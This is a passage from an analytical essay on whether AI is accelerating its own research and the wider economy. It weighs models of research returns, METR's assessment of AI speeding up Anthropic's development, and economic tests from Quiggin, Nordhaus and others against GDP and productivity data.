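The constant $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. If researchers duplicate one another's work, $\lambda$ is below 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, effort equals computing power $C$ times software efficiency, as Ord explains. Putting $L = CA$ into the equation gives

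$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth is hyperbolic if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the returns are 2. Research effort must then grow by about 41 percent with each doubling of software efficiency to keep the doublings at a steady pace. Each doubling also doubles the automated workforce, which is more than required, so the next doubling comes sooner. If the returns are 0.5, effort would have to quadruple each time. The workforce only doubles, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

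The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Returns to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Years for 5 doublings | Years for 10 doublings | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 1 | the same | 5 | 10 | never |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 31 | 1,023 | never |

Eth and Davidson estimated the returns by comparing the speed of past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. Software probably improved faster than the workforce grew, which puts the returns above 1. But researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If some of the progress came from that extra computing power, research effort grew faster than headcount, and the true returns are lower.

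For illustration, Li and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, which makes the returns about 1.4. This value of $\lambda$ is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas Ord takes $\lambda$ to be at most 1. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $\beta$ stayed the same, the returns would be 0.99, and each doubling would take slightly longer than the last. Whether the model predicts explosive growth therefore depends on small changes in numbers that nobody has measured well.

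### The time for one trip round the loop

The equation also assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but someone has to train a better AI system before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many generations of AI before its date. If every generation takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into ten years, and 40 finite improvements, however large, leave AI at a finite level. If each generation instead took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a finite time, and even a fixed improvement per generation would add up to infinity.

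Growth with a fixed generation time can still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues find that a fixed delay in the loop turns hyperbolic growth into a double exponential. With returns of 1.4 and a delay of six months, the total number of doublings would eventually double about every 13 months. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but there could still be a period of change too fast for people to follow.

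Training runs and experiments are the main obstacles to a shorter generation time. Training a new system can take months, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make both more efficient. After ten doublings of efficiency, a training run that now takes 90 days would take about two hours.

That works only if developers use the gains to train the same model faster. So far they have mostly trained more capable models instead, and longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute. A company under pressure to shorten the loop might choose faster training, but each generation would then improve less.

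New generations of models can still follow one another quickly. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The runs may have overlapped, so the gaps between them don't show how long a full cycle of AI-assisted development takes. Developers can also improve the tools around a model without training a new one.

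### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

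METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's capabilities index is fairly sensitive to method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

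METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have risen only 1.2-fold without AI's contribution.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even accurate answers could be consistent with METR's estimate. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all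 the work together would take about half as long.

Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup have risen as it included newer models. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR also had scores for unreleased models.

A separate Anthropic report in August said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees the risk of catastrophe from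 them was low.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

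Measures of how much companies use AI have risen even faster than measures of progress. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. They caution that this is not an estimate of research effort, because an agent may achieve much less or more in a workday than a person does.

### Strong enough to help, too weak to run alone

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their test adds up the effects of better software on further software progress:

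$$E = \varepsilon_{\text{self}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{research}}$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first is the direct effect of existing software on the pace of improvement, and it is weaker when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. The second is the effect of more efficient software on AI's capabilities, and the third is the effect of those capabilities on the pace of research. Acceleration sustains itself if $E$ exceeds 1.

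A loop below that threshold can still have a large effect while outside inputs grow. If research effort from outside the loop grows at a rate $n$, and the elasticities stay constant, software settles at a growth rate of

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-E}$$

Raising $E$ from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles this rate. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop that would still slow down if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

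Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's acceleration of AI research would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15 percent. They calculate a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that rate, productivity doubles every eight points rather than the required five. The gap is not very large, and the gain per point has been increasing. They conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

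Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. His chart of the loop's strength draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, so much of the disagreement must come from the model's inputs. He gives more weight to OpenAI's data on real research, where AI does worse than on tests, and to the growing resources needed to maintain the current pace. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

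Both estimates date from September, before METR published its assessment. METR's findings make the larger shortfall harder to believe, but they don't measure the gain per point under fixed inputs, because Anthropic's research computing and staff were not fixed during the year in question.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up technology in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities that most work requires. AI could improve rapidly in the narrow capabilities without improving as much in the broad ones.

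### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

Until a few months ago, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps next year (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

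Besides METR's assessment, he cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. But his main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024 AI models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to produce a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar reward.

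Ord objects that AI systems, though increasingly able to prove theorems, show little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mainly want to know which method works better. An AI researcher he knows argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because the main ideas were already available. AI systems that persistently combine known ideas might find many such missed opportunities.

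The analogy seems to hold better for generating ideas than for testing them. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a new training method has to be tested in experiments that use scarce chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Even mathematical results need careful checking when nobody has formalized them. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, and Li and colleagues report that three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

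The disagreement depends partly on how much of AI research consists of well-specified problems with solutions that are easy to test. Patel thinks most of it does, or soon will. Naam thinks real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and Cunningham and colleagues list human judgment, data and computing power for experiments as possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

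Patel and his critics also disagree about how much further progress each improvement makes possible. Patel's forecast does not require a self-sustaining loop. If full automation raised the pace of research tenfold, one year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate, even if the pace then stopped rising. That would be enough to transform AI, but nearly every part of the research would have to speed up. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their present speed, automating the rest could make research at most five times as fast.

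### How long an observer must watch

*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the October preprint by Li and colleagues, examines how soon anyone would be able to tell if the loop became self-sustaining. It models progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times, each multiplying AI capability by the same factor. The average rate of arrival is constant in steady exponential growth, while in accelerating growth each improvement makes the next one arrive a little sooner on average.

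An observer who watches the arrivals has to see enough of them to distinguish a rising rate from luck. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by $\ell$, the required number is approximately

$$n = (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

The value of $z$ depends on the error rate the observer accepts, and is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. If the acceleration per improvement is eight times weaker, the observer needs to see four times as many improvements.

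One example in the preprint assumes improvements of 10 percent each, an initial doubling time of about four and a half months and the earlier values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Each improvement raises the arrival rate by almost 4 percent. By the formula, the observer needs about 29 improvements to tell reliably that growth is accelerating. In the accelerating case, these take an average of 11 months, about two thirds of the average 17 months the model takes to reach infinity.

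If each improvement were 1 percent, the observer would need about 130 of them, but they would arrive within seven months. The observer can therefore detect the trend sooner from many small steps than from a few large ones. As the singularity gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time that remains.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume an ideal observer who knows the initial rate and exactly what acceleration to look for, and who sees every improvement as it happens. People outside AI companies see only occasional model releases and test scores.

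## The world economy today

If the doublings in chips, solar panels and software were speeding up everything else, growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces) should be rising. Governments publish GDP figures every quarter, so outsiders can check this more easily than they can check what happens inside AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* puts the historical average for world growth at 3.5 percent a year, which doubles output in 20 years. Recent growth has been about 3 percent, a doubling time of 23 years.

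The United States, where most of the AI boom is happening, also shows no clear break. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that real GDP growth stayed on its old trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Over much of the same period, from 2006 to 2022, the performance per dollar of graphics chips rose about 70-fold. Kurzweil admitted in his 2024 book that a "productivity puzzle" was a sticking point for his thesis. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, a rate at which it doubles in about 35 years. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small.

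AI's contribution through investment is easier to see. GDP includes a data centre as soon as a company builds it, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. By Epoch AI's estimate, AI investment rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of American output, so it added at most about 0.7 percent to output over that period. The true figure is lower, because GDP excludes the value of imported chips. Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so it would add nothing if companies spent the same hundreds of billions of dollars every year.

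### From one sector to the whole economy

The growth rate of an economy is an average of the growth rates of its sectors, weighted by their shares of spending:

$$g = s_1 g_1 + s_2 g_2 + \dots$$

Kling applies the same rule to computers, whose effect on overall productivity growth is their own productivity growth multiplied by their share of the economy.

Suppose a sector accounts for 1 percent of spending and doubles its output every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. The sector contributes one percentage point and the rest contributes 2.97, so the economy grows by just under 4 percent. Growth in later years depends on how the sector's price changes relative to other prices. The table shows the economy's growth, in percent a year, for three paths of that relative price.

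| Years from now | Price stays the same | Price halves each year | Price falls 60 percent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 53 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 89 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The sector's output grows about a thousandfold over the decade in all three columns. If its price stays the same, its share of spending reaches 22 percent after five years and 89 percent after ten, and the whole economy's growth rate rises toward the sector's. If its price falls by 60 percent a year, people buy twice as much each year but spend a fifth less on it, and the sector eventually adds almost nothing to total growth.

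Most technologies with short doubling times also have falling prices. The price of reaching a given score on AI tests, for example, falls by a factor of five to ten each year. We therefore can't work out how much AI adds to the economy by counting tokens or chips unless we also know what people pay for them.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

When the economist John Quiggin read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, he worked out the consequences for Moore's law in a blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), and repeated the argument a week later in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). If computers double in speed every two years, they become a thousand times faster in twenty. Quiggin thought this could mean two very different things.

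If computers went on doing mostly the same jobs, only faster and at almost no cost, computing would contribute less and less to growth, and the rest of the economy would carry on as before. Quiggin expected near stagnation in that case, because productivity growth outside computing had been slowing for decades.

Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, and each would then improve at the pace of computing. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where technical progress had run at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and jumped to 70 percent around 1990. He illustrated this with the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, but at one megabit per second that is only about 50 percent a year. Growth of 70 percent would require about seven megabits. An economy that grew by 70 percent a year would double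 every 16 months. Quiggin doubted that this would amount to Kurzweil's singularity, but wrote that a few such years would make "most current economic calculations irrelevant".

Which of the two happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, the same quantity that governs solar power's feedback loop. If it is above 1, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper and computing's share of the economy rises, while below 1 the share falls. In the table above, the elasticity is exactly 1 in the middle column and about 0.76 in the last. Growth of around 3 percent can continue indefinitely only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

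He suggested that one reason it might stay there is that some problems, such as weather forecasting, may need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only steady progress on them. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be a bit above 1, because information technology had taken a growing share of investment but still drove only a small part of the economy.

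Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), after reading a debate about AI and growth and realising that he had already sketched the analysis. He reissued it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with a new introduction applying it to AI tokens. He now says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. If AI transforms only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, he expects investors to lose most of the money they put into data centres. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, but says nobody can tell for sure.

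Computing's share of spending can rise slowly even if the elasticity is above 1. Suppose computing accounts for 5 percent of spending, its price falls by 30 percent a year, the elasticity is 1.2, and spending on everything else grows by 3 percent a year. Computing would then take about 70 years to reach half of all spending. A fairly stable share over two decades is therefore compatible with an elasticity somewhat above 1, and with much faster growth later.

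For AI chips alone, the elasticity looks much higher. Between 2023 and 2025, annual purchases of computing power grew 11.8-fold while the chips' performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold. If cheaper computing explained all of that increase in purchases, the elasticity would be nearly 3. But some of the increase surely came from better AI models, which made people want more computing at any price. The figure also describes a young market, and spending on chips can't keep growing at that pace.

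### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, asked the question about production as well as purchases. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; journal version 2021), he argues that the key issue is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour.

A standard way to write this is

$$Y = \left[a\,(BK)^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

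Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $B$ measures how much each unit of capital can do and $L$ is labour. The constant $a$ is a weight, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace labour with capital. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra capital is of little use without extra workers, and a fixed workforce limits output. If $\sigma$ is above 1, output can keep growing without more workers, and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income.

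Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labour is constant, $\sigma$ is 1.25 and $B$ grows by 10 percent a year. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because firms reinvest their output in capital that keeps getting better. Once capital produces nearly all output, output is proportional to $BK$, so the growth rate of capital rises in step with $B$, which grows exponentially. Output therefore grows as a double exponential, which has no finite-time singularity.

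Nordhaus worked out what signs should appear as an economy approaches such an acceleration, and looked for them in American data. The table follows the list of tests in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of his paper.

| What should happen | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | It was rising slowly | Passed |
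| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | They did not | Failed |
| Capital grows relative to output | It did not | Failed |
| Information takes a growing share of all capital | It did, slowly | Passed |
| Wages grow faster | Wage growth was slowing | Failed |

Some summaries, including one by Futurism, count seven tests and five failures. Even the two tests that passed put the singularity more than 100 years away, so Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

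The tests are a good way to check whether an acceleration has begun, but they are weaker evidence about how soon one could begin. In the simulation described above, if capital starts with 30 percent of income and grows by 3 percent a year, its share rises to only about 35 percent in the first decade. The model predicts a slow rise at an early stage, and extending it in a straight line would put the date of an acceleration too late. The tests also can't predict a change in $\sigma$. AI that could do most jobs would make capital a much better substitute for labour than past data suggest.

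Nordhaus's data end before the AI boom. Newer figures would most likely strengthen the result of the test on information's share of capital, because AI investment quickly doubled as a share of American output. They wouldn't clearly change the result of the test on capital goods prices. AI chips are getting cheaper no faster than computers did in the late twentieth century, and memory chips have recently become more expensive. The effects on productivity found so far are too small to turn the failed productivity test into a pass.

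### When the slowest task sets the pace

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed in 2017 what happens when machines take over some tasks and not others. Cunningham and colleagues credit them with working out the conditions under which automation by AI could make growth accelerate or even explode. In their model, output combines many tasks. If $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, then

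$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is negative, the tasks complement one another, so more of one task is worth little without more of the others. A hospital with free diagnoses still needs nurses. Suppose machines multiply the output of a share $\beta$ of the tasks by $X$ and the other tasks stay as they were. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\beta X^{\rho} + 1 - \beta\right)^{1/\rho}$$

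As $X$ goes to infinity, this approaches the finite limit $(1-\beta)^{1/\rho}$. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes when $\rho = -1$.

| Output of each automated task | Half of tasks automated | 90 percent automated | 99 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

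If machines do half the tasks, making them a thousand times better at those tasks instead of ten times better raises total output by only about a tenth. A commenter under John Q's first post pointed out that programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up the easy parts of a computation achieves little if the hard parts stay slow.

The ceilings are higher if people who lose their old tasks move to the remaining ones. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks, ten times as many people are available for each of the others, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. With half the tasks automated, it rises from 2 to 4. Binder's estimate that output could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in twenty applies to the strictest case, in which every task must expand in proportion. With $\rho = -1$ and free movement between tasks, the limit would be 400-fold.

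Automation can also continue for a long time without speeding up growth. Suppose that each year machines become able to do 2 percent of the tasks people still do, in practically unlimited amounts. With $\rho = -1$ and workers moving freely between tasks, output grows by about 4 percent a year, even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. Growth speeds up only if automation does, or if machines take over the last task and so remove the ceiling on output.

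Automation might well speed up. Genewein and colleagues expect that any tasks that still require people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. As other tasks become nearly free, most spending would go to the bottlenecks, so anyone who could automate one would make a fortune. But a task can be hard to automate even when the incentives are strong. Hospitals and schools have had good reasons to save labour for decades, and they still depend heavily on people.

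### The case for explosive growth

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against a much larger acceleration. They define explosive growth as roughly ten times the historical rate, or 30 percent a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. At that rate, the world economy would double every 2.6 years and grow about 30-fold in 13 years, which would take a century at 3.5 percent a year.

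They see three ways AI could cause this. First, AI workers could restore the old feedback between output, workers and ideas. Second, the AI workforce could grow very quickly. Third, a single large gain from automation would look explosive if it came fast enough, even without lasting acceleration. For example, if automation made output ten times larger, growth would average 26 percent a year if the gain took ten years, but less than 5 percent a year if it took fifty.

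Erdil and Besiroglu then weigh nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, slow automation and the physical limits to growth. They judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They are less sure how strictly governments will regulate AI, how far physical inputs will hold back production, how valuable superhuman abilities will be and how fast automation will happen. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it isn't justified. In *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, Pethokoukis (2023) quotes an estimate, evidently from their study, that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not".

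Someone could accept that estimate and still find each objection weak. If nine independent obstacles each had a 7.4 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 50 percent chance that none of them did. Answering the objections one by one is therefore not enough. In practice the obstacles are related, which makes the combined chance harder to calculate. For example, a government that feared uncontrollable AI would also regulate it more strictly. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay describes the review as useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods.

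Besiroglu also defended the case in a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. In Clancy's *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Besiroglu says growth of 20 percent a year or more is fairly likely if AI can do every kind of human mental work. Clancy expects advanced AI to speed up growth somewhat but thinks 20 percent is unlikely. Epoch AI recommends moderate confidence because it sees no justification for treating such growth as certain or ruling it out. When Epoch added bottlenecks such as labour frictions and investors' uncertainty to its GATE model, growth slowed less than Epoch had expected.

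### Forecasts from 3 percent to 30

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of how much AI will raise productivity. He calculated that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for about 4.6 percent of the economy's work, cutting the cost of that work by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year.

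| Forecast or threshold | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| World economy without further AI effects | 3 | 23.4 |
| With Acemoglu's estimate added | 3.07 | 22.9 |
| With RAND's estimate for full replacement of workers | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Threshold in the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu | 20 | 3.8 |
| GATE's default result for 2027 | 23 | 3.3 |
| Explosive growth | 30 | 2.6 |

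The forecasts differ so widely mainly because they assume different technologies. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence while most economists do not. The low estimates cover only recent models such as GPT-4 and allow for slow adoption and for demand that runs out. The high ones assume AI that replaces labour and speeds up its own improvement. Acemoglu's estimate could therefore be right for the AI of 2024 but far too low for later systems.

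Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August bet on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll.

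At those stakes, the believers in fast growth break even on average if its chance is 20 percent. This figure may not match their actual beliefs, since 240,000 dollars would probably matter less to them if they won in a world of sudden abundance, and they might therefore want better odds. However, the threshold is hard to reach by accident, and measuring from the previous peak rules out a mere recovery from a recession.

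### Could GDP be missing it?

Errors in measuring GDP could hide an acceleration in growth only if those errors have been getting larger. Defenders of the singularity thesis can correctly object that GDP leaves out most of the value of free services and that statisticians struggle to compare a new product with the one it replaced, but both problems also applied to electric light and antibiotics.

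For official statistics to miss a large acceleration in growth, the unmeasured output would have to become very large. If true growth had been 6 percent a year for a decade while the statistics showed 3 percent, true output would end up a third larger than measured output. In the United States, the unmeasured output would be worth around $10 trillion a year, or $30,000 per person. Few people would value free chatbots and search engines at anything like that much, although they do get more from them than they pay.

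Evidence that doesn't depend on GDP supports the same conclusion. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany, in which about 80 percent reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. Firms can judge their own productivity without national statistics, though they can easily overlook small gains. Growth in world electricity use hasn't noticeably accelerated either. A boom in factories and robots should show up in electricity use, although better software wouldn't.

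The argument that GDP lags behind technology is more convincing than the argument that GDP mismeasures it. Coyle and Hampton's point that firms need time to adapt to computing also applies to AI. The survey covers three years in which AI agents were mostly much weaker than they are now, so it can't rule out large gains later. But a lag supports only a forecast, not the claim that the singularity has already begun. The forecast also needs a date to be testable. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would have to double its growth rate almost three times in seven years to reach 15 percent by 2033.
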